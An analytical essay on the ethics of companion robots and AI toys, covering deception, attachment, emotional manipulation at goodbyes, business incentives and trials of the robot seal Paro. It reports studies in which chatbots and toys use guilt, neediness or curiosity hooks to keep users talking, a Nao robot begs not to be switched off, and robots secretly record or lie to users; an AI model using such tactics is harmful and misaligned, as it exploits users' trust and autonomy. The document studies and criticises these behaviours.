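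Others think the search for an inner state is misguided. Danaher describes the view of Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who hold that displays of emotion help people and robots coordinate, and that we should judge a display by how well it does this. Their view explains why a robot's drooping head can usefully signal a low battery, but it does not help Sparrow's grandparents, who wanted company.

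### Hidden abilities as betrayal

Danaher is much stricter about concealed recording. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a sale, and thick ones, such as friendship, in which a shared history and a sense of belonging create duties of loyalty. Betrayal destroys a thick relation, typically for the benefit of a third party. Danaher argues that a robot that laughs with its user and shares her days can enter a thick relation with her, and that companies that market robots as friends must accept the duties of friendship. If Joan's robot secretly passed her conversations to its manufacturer, it would betray her. The manufacturer could not excuse this by saying that the robot owed its loyalty to the company, because Joan is the one who shares her life with the robot.

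Loyalty could also require the robot to mislead other people. Danaher expects robots to sometimes deceive outsiders on their users' behalf, as a father might cover for a son who has committed vandalism. Joan's robot might tell Claire that her mother was asleep when Joan did not want to talk. Claire, who pays for the robot, might call that a betrayal too.

Danaher acknowledges that the argument has an odd consequence. If the friendship is an illusion, as Sparrow believes, there is no thick relation to betray. But Danaher also mentions a simpler basis for the same protection, the duty of loyalty that the law imposes on lawyers and trustees. Such a duty could bind the company whether or not a robot can be anyone's friend. This seems the better basis, since the secret recording is wrong because somebody exploited a person's trust in the device.

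Superficial and hidden states may also be hard to keep apart. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues report an objection by another researcher, Sætra, that people infer hidden states from superficial ones. If a robot looks affectionate, Joan may assume that it would not record her, so a harmless display of feeling can make the recording easier to conceal.

### Deception that nobody intended

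A maker might object that it never meant to fool anyone. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whose focus groups are described above, think deception requires an intention to create a false belief. They see no deception in the use of Paro, the robot seal, because it can comfort people who know it is not a real seal.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, disagree, arguing that deception does not require intent. Birds avoid the edible viceroy butterfly because its markings resemble those of an inedible butterfly, though no one intended to deceive them. Manufacturers made ordinary baby dolls for children, but some people with dementia believe the dolls are real babies, try to feed them and give up their own beds for them. In the same way, a person who believes that a robot loves her has been deceived, whatever its designers intended.

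Sharkey and Sharkey judge a robot's simulated feelings by whether any false belief they create is likely to harm the person or society. They describe two kinds of harm. People who think a robot cares about them may neglect human friends or confide in it without realising who will receive the information, and their families may visit less. People who overestimate what a robot understands may rely on it for tasks it cannot handle, such as judging whether a child picking up scissors is starting a craft project or about to poke them into a toaster. They admit that much of this is speculative, partly because no ethics committee would approve an experiment that left babies with robots.

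They hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deceptions they should have foreseen. For sensitive uses, such as the care of young children or frail older people, they suggest banning a robot unless its maker can show that it improves well-being, much as drug companies must provide evidence about their products.

This account fits companies that mean well but design carelessly. It also shows where Sharkey and Sharkey disagree with Sparrow. A widower might see his friends, sleep well and wrongly believe that his robot loves him. Sharkey and Sharkey would say that he is deceived but may not be wronged. Sparrow would say that the false belief itself makes his life worse, so studies of his mood or health could not settle the disagreement.

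### Joining in the pretence

Perhaps many users are not fooled. Sharkey and Sharkey discuss a proposal by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who compares such technology to a magic show that performers and audience create together. The audience knows it is watching a trick and enjoys it. On this view, Joan can say goodnight to her robot the way other people talk to their cars.

That probably describes many adults, but knowing that something is a trick does not stop people from reacting to it. Sætra calls it partial deception when someone consciously knows that a robot is a machine but subconsciously responds as if it were not, and full deception when someone believes that it is a human or an animal. People can also dislike a pretence they have seen through. According to The Ethics Centre's *Can robots solve our aged care crisis*, an overview from McMaster University found that older adults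 preferred a robot that could interact like a real person, yet regarded a relationship with a humanoid robot as "counterfeit, a deception".

Young children are very good at pretending, but a talking robot gives them less control over the game than a teddy bear does. A child playing with a teddy bear supplies its side of the conversation and can decide that it is not sad any more. The robot supplies its own lines, and a five-year-old may not know that a company is behind them. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that very young children understand that they are watching an illusion, as the audience at a magic show does. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) use the term "Santa Claus AI" for one version of this problem, in which a robot tells a child how much it learns when she reads to it, and someone has to decide when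 and how to tell her that it is not a person.

The pretence view is least convincing for people with advanced dementia. Wei Qi Koh, a researcher quoted in AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’*, reports that when some robot pets ran out of battery, people thought the pets had died. Someone who believes this is not pretending. Others may recognise the robot as a machine in the morning but forget by evening, so a carer cannot assume that a person who was pretending earlier still is.

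### When a lie might be kind

It is harder to say whether deceiving these users can be acceptable. Andreas Matthias took up this question in his 2015 paper *Robot Lies in Health Care*. Sharkey and Sharkey report his view that a machine that says "I love you" necessarily deceives, because it has no such feeling, even if its makers foresaw the effect without intending it. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) discusses whether robots should tell "white lies" to spare people with dementia emotional distress.

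Danaher writes that Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell accept a robot's deception when it serves a greater good. Babel and colleagues want the user or a guardian to give explicit consent before a robot deceives anyone, after a conversation about what the robot may do and what could go wrong. They would allow a robot to claim feelings outright only in rare cases where a life is at stake, such as keeping a suicidal person talking until human help arrives.

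Suppose a woman with dementia asks a robot every evening where her husband is, though he died six years ago. The truth would make her grieve again each time, so a gentle evasion could do more good. But if the robot says he will be home at seven, she may wait by the door. Asking her about tomorrow's lunch might spare her both the grief and the waiting. She could also have said which answer she would want while she was still able to. A guardian's permission is a weaker substitute for her own choice, especially if the guardian is tired of hearing the question.

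### How the public judges the three types

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's categories on 498 people recruited online. Each participant read one of three short stories. In one, a robot carer lets an older woman believe that her dead husband is alive. In another, a robot housekeeper in a rented holiday home secretly records the guests. In the third, a robot in a home goods shop says that it is in pain while helping a worker move something heavy, and the worker has a colleague take the robot's place.

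| Story and type | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Named a deceiver besides the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead husband (external) | +22.7 | 62.4 | about 21% |
| Pretended pain (superficial) | −39.3 | 60.4 | about 25% |
| Secret recording (hidden) | −74.6 | 78.3 | about 80% |

Participants strongly condemned the secret recording, as Danaher would expect. When Rosero and colleagues asked whether anyone else had been deceptive, 111 of the 161 people who read that story named the owner or manager of the property, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. If Claire secretly set her mother's robot to record, people would probably blame Claire more than the manufacturer.

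Participants found pretended pain about as deceptive as the lie about the husband and disapproved of it much more. This is a difficulty for Danaher, who thinks such signals are usually not deceptive at all. He could answer that a survey records what people think rather than what they ought to think, a point he makes about other studies of moral expectations.

The stories differed in their consequences as well as in the type of deception. The lie protected Maria from grief, while the robot's complaint left a colleague with extra work. Participants might have judged a robot much less harshly for pretending to be pleased to see someone. Depending on the story, between 60 and 72 per cent of participants explicitly identified the behaviour the researchers meant, so some of the others may have been rating a different behaviour. Opinions about Maria varied widely, and the participants, whose average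 age was 37, were judging a situation that was not their own.

### Telling users "I am a robot"

One remedy is for the robot to tell users that it is a machine. ElliQ's makers promise that it will never pass itself off as human, and the engineer Matthias Scheutz has suggested that the law should require robots to keep reminding users that they are dealing with a machine without emotions. ("Standards and laws that set values for all designs" covers existing legal duties.) Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that such reminders would stop people from becoming attached, and worry that they could spoil the comfort a robot pet gives.

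Babel and colleagues sort designs into four levels. At level 0, a machine claims no human traits. At level 1, it has a humanlike face or voice but is open about being a machine. A level 2 robot says things like "I believe in you!" and leaves users to draw their own conclusions. A level 3 robot claims to love or miss them. Babel and colleagues think level 1 should be the standard for most uses, but note research that casts doubt on whether an openly mechanical robot can work as a tutor or companion.

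A reminder could change what users believe without changing how they feel or act. Babel and colleagues cite evidence that people behave more positively towards humanlike systems even when the systems are explicit about being machines. They also describe an experiment in which a small Nao robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It swayed them significantly more by saying that using its guess would make it happy than by referring to its computer vision. The participants could see that they were dealing with a robot, and a feeling it did not have still moved them. But the experiment compared two kinds of appeal. It did not compare a robot that openly denied having feelings with one that did not, so it cannot show how much a disclaimer would have helped. (The use of such appeals to keep people engaged is discussed in "Attachment and emotional manipulation".)

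A direct test would give similar robots to two groups of users and regularly remind only one group that the robot has no feelings. It would separately measure whether users think the robot cares about them, how much it comforts them, and what they will tell it or do for it. If the reminders corrected the belief but the comfort remained, that would be evidence against Sparrow's view that the comfort depends on delusion. If reminded users confided in the robot as freely as the others, manufacturers could not rely on reminders to protect users' privacy.

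How often the robot repeats the reminder also matters. Joan would soon stop noticing it if she heard it every morning, but a woman with dementia might take it as new each time and keep learning that the animal in her lap is not alive.

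## Attachment and emotional manipulation

A user can know that a robot has no feelings and still find it hard to leave the room when it asks her to stay. Her fondness for the robot gives the people who control its software some influence over her, which they can use for her benefit or their own. ("Whether simulated feelings deceive" discusses whether such a robot deceives her.)

### How a one-sided bond forms

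A social robot's influence over its user usually develops in four steps. The robot gives social cues, such as a face, a voice or a wagging tail, and the user reads feelings into them. Over weeks or months she may become attached, meaning she seeks the robot's company, misses it and would be upset to lose it. Refusing one of its requests can then feel like letting somebody down.

Researchers are learning how to make robots better at expressing emotion and arousing empathy. In *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?*, Yip and Macdonald (2026) compared faces and sounds for Qoobo, a robot cushion with a swinging tail. Their 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that added five faces and five kinds of sound to the cushion. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), the volunteers ranked the combinations by how clearly they expressed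 an emotion, how much empathy they aroused and how well they suited the robot. Animal-like and anime-style faces both did well, and anime-style faces can be more expressive than a real animal's. Faces conveyed emotion better than sounds did. The volunteers found human sounds easier to interpret than animal sounds but liked them less.

The volunteers said that being able to read the robot's emotions mattered a lot to them, yet it had little effect on which designs they preferred. People may not know what draws them to a robot, and a company that tests many faces could learn more about this than its customers know. Macdonald hopes that owners will use such findings to customise their own robots, which would give them some of that knowledge. But the experiment measured first impressions and did not test whether anyone became attached.

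Attachment probably depends more on what happens later. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers AI toys, lists features that encourage it: the toy remembers earlier conversations, often uses the child's name, and responds with apparent concern or excitement to what she has been doing. Not every toy has all of these features. When the consumer group PIRG tested Miko 3, the robot usually forgot what a tester had just told it.

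In a 2012 book chapter, the engineer Matthias Scheutz warned of the dangers of unidirectional emotional bonds between people and robots. He pointed out that people form such bonds even with machines that weren't designed for company, such as robot vacuum cleaners and soldiers' bomb-disposal robots. His main worry was that a robot need not have any equivalent of the guilt that usually restrains people from taking advantage of a devoted friend. Its maker could therefore have it recommend products to an owner who would hate to disappoint it.

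### A robot that asks to stay on

A robot's plea can sway people even when they have had little time to bond with it. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, had people spend about ten minutes with a small Nao robot. Participants planned a week's activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. They thought they were testing an algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's scripted replies. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others.

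At the end of the session, a voice over a loudspeaker told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, Nao then begged them not to and said that it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on. Only one of the 42 people whose robot stayed silent left it on. Among participants who switched the robot off, the average time before they tried was 10 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not.

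The friendlier conversation made no significant difference to whether people left Nao on. People hesitated longest when the businesslike version objected, for an average of 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 when the friendly version did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden show of fear clashed with the impression people had formed of the businesslike robot. Hesitation times in this group varied so much that a few very slow participants may account for a good part of the difference. Participants liked the friendly robot better and, as a result, felt more stress after the choice.

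Some of the people who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or afraid of pressing the wrong button. Leaving it on required no sacrifice, and 30 of the 43 still switched it off despite the plea. The participants were nearly all students, with an average age of 23. The experiment is good evidence that a robot's plea can affect adults who have just met it, but it does not show that they would give up money or time for it.

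### What makes influence manipulative

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes PIRG's tests of the robot Miko 3, in which a researcher asked it how it would feel if he or she left. Miko 3 replied, "I would feel very sad if you went away", and added that the researcher meant a lot to it. If it said this to a six-year-old who wanted to go outside and play, whether that was manipulation would depend partly on the definition.

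Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is **hidden influence** that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The child hears every word of Miko 3's sentence, but she cannot see that a company may profit if she stays. Under this definition, an adult who recognises the sentence as a sales technique would not be manipulated, even if she gave in. The definition seems too narrow, because people can know that a relative is making them feel guilty and still reasonably call it manipulation.

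Another view is that manipulation **bypasses reason**. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. But the six-year-old may be reasoning well from the false belief that the robot can be sad, since a friend's sadness would be a reason to stay. The definition fits better if the sentence upsets her so much that she stops thinking about what she wants. It can also cover too much, since a warm smile or a cheerful tune influences people without prompting them to reflect.

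A third group of definitions treats manipulation as **exploiting weakness**. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) apply this idea to companion chatbots. They look for messages that invoke a specific emotion, come after the user has clearly signalled that she is leaving, and try to override her intention by exploiting emotional vulnerability. This kind of definition fits the case of the six-year-old best, because many children her age think that toys have feelings, and the robot would be using that belief to keep her indoors.

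Defining manipulation as exploiting weakness is also difficult, because a language model may produce a sentence like "I'll miss you" without anyone at the company having planned it. The company can still be responsible if it learns of the behaviour and leaves it in place. Whether the sentence exploits a weakness also depends on the listener. Joan might laugh and close the door if her robot said it as she was leaving, but if she turned back every time, the same words would be exploiting her loneliness.

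It also matters that the PIRG researcher asked the question. A robot puts pressure on a child if it volunteers its sadness when she has only said goodbye, but it may just be continuing her game if she asks. Miko 3 could still have played along without giving the researcher a reason to stay, for example by saying that robots don't get sad and that it hoped she would have fun.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

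The best evidence about such replies comes from software on phones and computers. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found a farewell in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations in three collections of chats. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two people classified the replies. Together, five of the apps answered 37.4 per cent of their 1,000 farewells with at least one manipulative tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or describing a hand grabbing the user's arm. The rates ranged from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth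 app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used such tactics.

The test does not show that the companies wanted these replies. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend may give clingy replies because such characters behave that way in stories. Flourish, however, shows that a companion can let users leave.

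De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

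| Jessie's reply | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
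| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five replies kept people significantly longer than the neutral one. The smallest effect came from the reply most like the sad robot's, in which Jessie said it existed only for the user and begged her not to leave. Even that reply kept people more than two and a half times as long and drew four times as many messages as a neutral goodbye.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to send a few extra messages without staying much longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt did not explain the results for any of the replies. The researchers had suspected that guilt might not, because people rarely feel guilty towards someone they met fifteen minutes earlier. Guilt might matter much more after months of daily company, but the experiment could not test that.

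Politeness also kept people talking. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after Jessie's reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. When Jessie had said it needed them, just over half answered politely, and one participant reassured the program that it had been "more than enough".

Judging by the ratings in the last column, the market may not solve the problem. Neediness and force put people off, so a company that uses them risks losing customers. The promise of one more thing held people longest and did not make them more likely to want to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company could therefore keep using this tactic, the most effective one, even if it dropped those that drive customers away.

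Some of this probably carries over to robots. A talking robot can run on the same kind of language model, and people say goodbye to robots too. They may well be more polite to something that has turned its head to look at them. A robot can also plead without words, and it stays in the room when a phone would be back in a pocket. But the exact figures should not be applied to Miko 3 or ElliQ, because nobody in these experiments was a child or had a long relationship with Jessie, and because leaving the house lets people escape a robot more completely than a phone that sends notifications.

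### What testers heard from AI toys

PIRG and Common Sense Media tested physical products for children. PIRG's researchers bought four AI toys and fully tested three: a plush rocket called Grok from Curio, a teddy bear called Kumma from FoloToy, and Miko 3. The fourth could not stay connected to the internet.

Murray and colleagues told the toys in various ways that they were leaving. Kumma said that was fine and that it would be there whenever they wanted to talk. Grok sometimes wished them a great time and sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead. Miko 3 offered to come along, or said it would stay as long as they wanted. When one researcher asked to go, the robot looked scared, shook its body as if to refuse and proposed another activity. When told "I want to play with my friends", it started a nursery-rhyme video. The researchers could not tell whether the video was meant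 to keep children from leaving. The robot may have misunderstood, since it also misheard its own name as the title of a violent video game.

Common Sense Media tested three toys: Miko 3, Bondu (a stuffed dinosaur) and Grem (a plush alien made by Curio). The testers used accounts that gave the child's age as between 6 and 13. When a tester asked Miko 3 whether it liked talking as much as the tester did, it replied, "Not as much as I like you." It also agreed to talk all night. When a tester suggested that they might be using Bondu too much, the toy insisted that it was "real as your friend". When left alone, Bondu sent several messages to restart the conversation. Common Sense Media judged 27 per cent of the toys' responses unsuitable for children, but that figure covers subjects such as drugs and dangerous stunts as well as emotional boundaries.

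These were uncontrolled product tests by organisations that campaign on behalf of consumers and children. Adults played the children and often chose questions likely to cause trouble, and each organisation decided which exchanges to publish. The 27 per cent is therefore not an estimate of what a child hears in ordinary play. In Common Sense Media's own poll, only 4 per cent of parents whose children used AI toys said that the toy had said something inappropriate, although parents do not hear every conversation. Neither organisation compared the toys with versions that said a plain goodbye, or measured whether a real child stayed longer or became attached. The tests do show that the toys can say these things, and the evidence is strongest for Miko 3, which made emotional appeals to two separate teams.

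The makers' replies have mostly been about safety in general. Curio defended its guardrails in a statement to NPR that Michigan Public (2025) carried. In CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), Curio said it supports clearer industry standards, including "emotional safeguards", and independent evaluation. FoloToy changed Kumma after an internal safety audit, according to The National (2025), but PIRG's most serious complaint about that toy was its sexual conversation. The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not respond to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). ("Standards and laws that set values for all designs" covers proposals to ban AI toys.)

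Many parents do not want the friendship that makers of AI toys advertise. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,004 parents of children aged eight or under in December 2025. Only 22 per cent wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56 per cent explicitly did not. Yet the Miko 3 box contains a card that addresses the child as "Dear best buddy".

### How companies profit from attachment

A company that charges a monthly fee earns more from customers who find it hard to leave. Murray and colleagues report that Miko Max, which unlocks extra games, videos and stories, costs $14.99 a month. If, hypothetically, a tenth of subscribers cancelled each month, the average subscriber would stay for ten months and pay about $150. If attachment to the robot halved that rate, the averages would rise to 20 months and about $300. The company therefore has an incentive to encourage attachment, whether or not the robot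 benefits the child.

The child who becomes attached to a toy is usually not the person who pays for it. After each exchange, Miko 3 shows four suggestions on its screen, some of which open content that only subscribers can use. A child who taps on Disney stories and finds them locked may well ask her parents for them. Common Sense Media found that some toys present themselves as always available but limit free use to 30 hours a month. If a parent refuses to pay for more, the child loses what she sees as a friend.

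Design teams may be tempted to measure success by time spent with the product because software records it automatically. A team can see within days whether a new goodbye made conversations longer, but might need months to find out whether it made children lonelier. If the team keeps whichever version produces the longest conversations, it can end up with a goodbye such as "one more thing" even if nobody decided to manipulate children. Miko 3 also rewards daily use with virtual gems that children can exchange for stickers.

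Longer conversations can reduce profit when a company charges a flat fee, because running a language model costs money. Such a company might prefer a subscriber who is devoted to the robot but says little to it. A company that sells advertising or extra hours has a stronger incentive to prolong conversations. Common Sense Media makes the stronger claim that the toys' business model depends on emotional bonds, but it bases this on how the toys behave and what the companies charge for, not on the companies' accounts or internal plans.

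Parents could act as a check if they knew what was happening. But Miko's app showed 19 minutes of use in a week when PIRG's researchers had used the robot for more than an hour. The paid version advertises limits on screen time, but when the researchers set a limit of 30 minutes a day, the robot kept working past it.

Attachment can also help companies collect personal information. Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argued in a 2019 paper that cuteness in home robots can be a "dark pattern", a design that gets people to act against their own interests. They reason that a round, childlike robot makes its owner feel protective and unguarded when she should be deciding what it may record. She enjoys the robot immediately, while any harm from the data may come years later, if at all. The company can also learn about her emotions from her affectionate responses to the robot, and she would be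 unlikely to describe those emotions to a plain black box with a microphone.

According to Murray and colleagues, Miko's privacy policy allows the company to collect information about a child's "emotional states", store biometric data such as face scans for up to three years, and share some information with unnamed business and advertising partners. PIRG did not find that Miko had made the robot cute in order to gather such data, and companies also make toys cute because children like them that way. Lacey and Caudwell's argument is more persuasive as a reason to collect less data through an endearing robot than as proof of the designers' intentions.

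Cuteness may affect animals too. *The prevalence and potential problem of cuteness* compares the babyish features of robot dogs with those of real breeds and urges designers who imitate animals to consider the animals' well-being.

### When the company switches the companion off

Moxie was a talking robot for children aged about five to ten, made by the company Embodied. It cost about $800 and helped children practise social skills, such as taking turns and naming their feelings. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because an investment had fallen through. Moxie's conversations depended on the company's servers, so the robots would soon stop working. Embodied told most owners that it could not refund them, and provided a letter to help parents explain the loss to their children. Some parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye.

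Embodied had encouraged children to become attached to a robot that it could keep running only while investors paid for it. The children who had responded best to Moxie had the most to lose, and some of them had the robot because they found friendships difficult. Nobody at the company seems to have wanted this outcome, and the letter was considerate.

Volunteers and former staff later helped produce OpenMoxie, free software that lets an owner run the robot from a home computer. It kept some robots working, but only in families that heard about it in time and had someone who could install it. Embodied could have prepared such software before selling the first robot, when it still had money for testing.

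Users can lose a companion even while the company that makes it stays in business. De Freitas and colleagues mention that users of the chatbot Replika reacted with something like grief when its maker removed erotic role-play. Replika was still available, but to those users it was no longer the same companion. An update could change Joan's robot in the same way. The manufacturer could also raise its price, knowing that Joan cannot take the robot's memory of her to a competitor.

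### Pets, dolls and therapists

Defenders of companion robots can point out that people have always loved things that could not fully love them back. Children grieve for lost teddy bears, but parents seldom see this as a reason to forbid them. The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott thought that a favourite blanket or toy helps a young child cope with being apart from her mother. Adults become attached to cars and houses. Dogs whine when their owners leave, much as a robot that acts sad might.

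The comparison shows that one-sided attachment is not harmful in itself, but it fails at the fourth step, influence. A blanket makes no requests, and when a dog does, its distress is real, so an owner who turns back is responding to an animal that needs her. A robot can plead with her in the same way when there is no good evidence that anyone is suffering, and a company can adjust the plea until more people turn back.

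Therapy provides a stronger defence of emotionally expressive robots, because a cold robot may be useless to the people who most need help. A child who is afraid to speak in class will not practise with a machine that answers impersonally. Babel and colleagues might let a robot claim feelings outright in rare cases, such as telling a patient on chemotherapy that it will be very upset if she misses her medicine.

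Human therapists are warm too, but they work under conditions that companion robots usually lack. A therapist plans for the treatment to end, has professional duties to the patient, and would be behaving badly if she wept whenever someone cancelled an appointment. The chemotherapy robot would be easier to defend if the patient had chosen the method herself, could stop it at any time, and no longer heard such pleas once the treatment was over. Paro, the robot seal, gives comfort without being able to ask anyone to stay. Warmth and pleading are separate features, and a designer can include one without the other. ("Whether companion robots benefit their users" examines how much good the comfort does.)

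*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report from Stanford University's Tech Impact and Policy Center, takes a similar position on chatbots. It grew out of a workshop that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, helped to organise, with OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI also taking part. It describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", since people also turn to general-purpose assistants for company. It finds that the features that can reduce loneliness or help people practise social skills can also lead to dependency, isolation and manipulation, and it leaves open whether the overall effect is good. Its clearest recommendation is that companions should prepare people for human relationships rather than replace them.

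Participants reasonably disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should encourage, and about when protecting adults becomes paternalism. If an adult knows what her robot is and would rather spend Sunday with it than with her cousins, nobody should redesign it to send her out. The case for strict limits is much stronger for a six-year-old, who cannot yet understand what she might be giving up.

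### Warmth without pressure

A designer can keep most of a robot's warmth and remove most of its power to exploit. The differences show up at particular moments:

| Moment | Warm design | Exploitative design |
|---|---|---|
| A child says goodbye | The robot says "Have fun!" and stops | It pleads, asks a question or promises a secret |
| Nobody has spoken to it all day | It waits, apart from reminders the user has asked for | It calls out until somebody answers |
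| A user confides in it | It listens, and the company stores only what the robot needs | It encourages her to say more, and the company adds this to a profile |
| A free trial is ending | The company writes to the parent in advance | The robot tells the child that it can't play until somebody pays |
| The company closes | Basic functions continue without its servers | The robot stops working |

Companies could easily test the first of these by saying goodbye to the robot a thousand times, varying the wording and the length of the conversation beforehand, and counting the replies that contain a plea, a question or an offer. Flourish produced none in 200 attempts, so a strict limit is realistic. It would need a few exceptions. For example, if Joan says goodnight while a pan is burning on the stove, the robot should keep talking.

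Affection is harder to deal with when it puts no pressure on anyone at the time. A robot that greets Joan brightly when she comes home doesn't stop her from going out, and the greeting may be the best moment of her afternoon. It will also make her fonder of the robot, and so less likely to cancel when the price goes up. It would be better to keep the greeting and protect her by limiting what the company can do with her fondness, through a price fixed in advance, a ban on selling through the robot, and a copy of its memories that she can keep.

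## Whether companion robots benefit their users

A companion robot could protect its user's privacy and never object when she goes out, yet still not benefit her. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare people who have one with similar people who do not. They have done this on a large scale for Paro, the robot seal, with people who have dementia. The evidence on ElliQ, talking toys and robots that coach people's mental wellbeing is much more limited.

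### Use, satisfaction and benefit

Makers and funders often report how much people use a robot. According to LeadingAge, an American association of aged-care providers, participants in the first year of New York State's ElliQ programme interacted with the robot more than 30 times a day, six days a week, for a total of 23 minutes a day. The average interaction therefore lasted less than a minute. Such figures show that people are still using the robot, but not whether it benefits them. Joan's count would also go up if the robot kept mishearing her, or if she talked to it because Claire had stopped ringing.

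Satisfaction is closer to benefit, but it has its own faults. Someone who receives an expensive robot free may not like to complain, and people who can't stand it may send it back before anyone surveys them. Other measures are more informative, though each of them misses something too:

| Outcome | How researchers can measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | A questionnaire such as the UCLA scale, which asks how often a person lacks companionship or feels left out | She may feel less lonely while seeing fewer people |
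| Human contact | Counts of visits, calls and outings | Whether she enjoyed them |
| Agitation | Staff ratings or coded video of behaviour such as shouting and pacing | A quiet resident may be withdrawn, not content |
| Staff time | Minutes of work, including charging, cleaning and supervising the robot | Whether the care was any good |

Even a good measure can mislead without a control group of similar people who do not get the robot. Fortune (2023) describes a New York user named Elicati, whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She wondered whether she could have got through the following months without ElliQ. When she fell, it heard her call and rang her neighbour. She may be right about what it did for her. But grief usually eases with time, and agencies give companions to people when they are lonely, so average loneliness would probably fall over the next year even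 if the robots did nothing. A control group would show how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

### Paro and people with dementia

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial of Paro, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers assigned whole homes at random so that residents would not come across another group's seal. Nine homes received Paro, ten received the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and nine carried on as usual. In both seal groups, a researcher left each resident alone with the seal for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. Other researchers coded videos for how long each person looked at the seal, spoke, showed pleasure or seemed agitated.

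The table gives the main results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Outcome | Paro compared with the disabled seal | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | Does not apply |
| Verbal engagement with the seal | 0.29 | Does not apply |
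| Pleasure | No significant difference | 0.20 |
| Less agitation, on video | No significant difference | 0.12 |
| Less agitation, rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

A robotic seal that moves and coos holds people's attention better than a seal that does not. Its effects on mood and agitation were small, and the trial could not show that the robotics caused them.

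The disabled seal may still have been less effective than Paro. Compared with usual care, it reduced agitation about three fifths as much as Paro did and increased pleasure less than a third as much, and neither of its gains was statistically significant. A bigger trial might well show that the movement and sounds add some pleasure. The staff ratings are weak evidence either way, because many care workers left the forms incomplete or blank.

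Some of the effect was novelty. Paro's advantage over usual care in pleasure fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth, and it had disappeared five weeks after the sessions ended. Anger also rose slightly in the early weeks. Judging from the videos, a few residents seemed cross because the seal had interrupted them, other people kept handling it, or somebody took it away.

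*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* summarises a further analysis, which found that residents with less agitation and milder cognitive impairment gained more. The analysis recommended reserving Paro for people with low to moderate agitation. This is awkward for care homes, which may be keenest to try the robot on the residents who are hardest to calm.

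Smaller studies are somewhat more favourable. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a review, includes a New Zealand trial in which 17 people spent time with Paro and 17 did crafts, watched films or played bingo. Loneliness and depression fell slightly with Paro, but quality of life did not clearly change. Another review, *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, found two studies in which Paro reduced the need to medicate symptoms such as anxiety or agitation. That could matter more than a few minutes of pleasure, since Moyle and colleagues note that the drugs have adverse effects.

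The most recent trial, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026), compared one session a week with three among 85 residents of six Japanese group homes. For a month, staff put Paro on the day-room table for an hour per session and mostly let residents interact with it on their own. Staff also rated the residents' symptoms and how burdensome they found those symptoms. The burden score, out of 60, fell from 5.8 to 3.0 with three sessions a week and rose from 9.5 to 10.0 with one. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for burden but not for the symptoms themselves.

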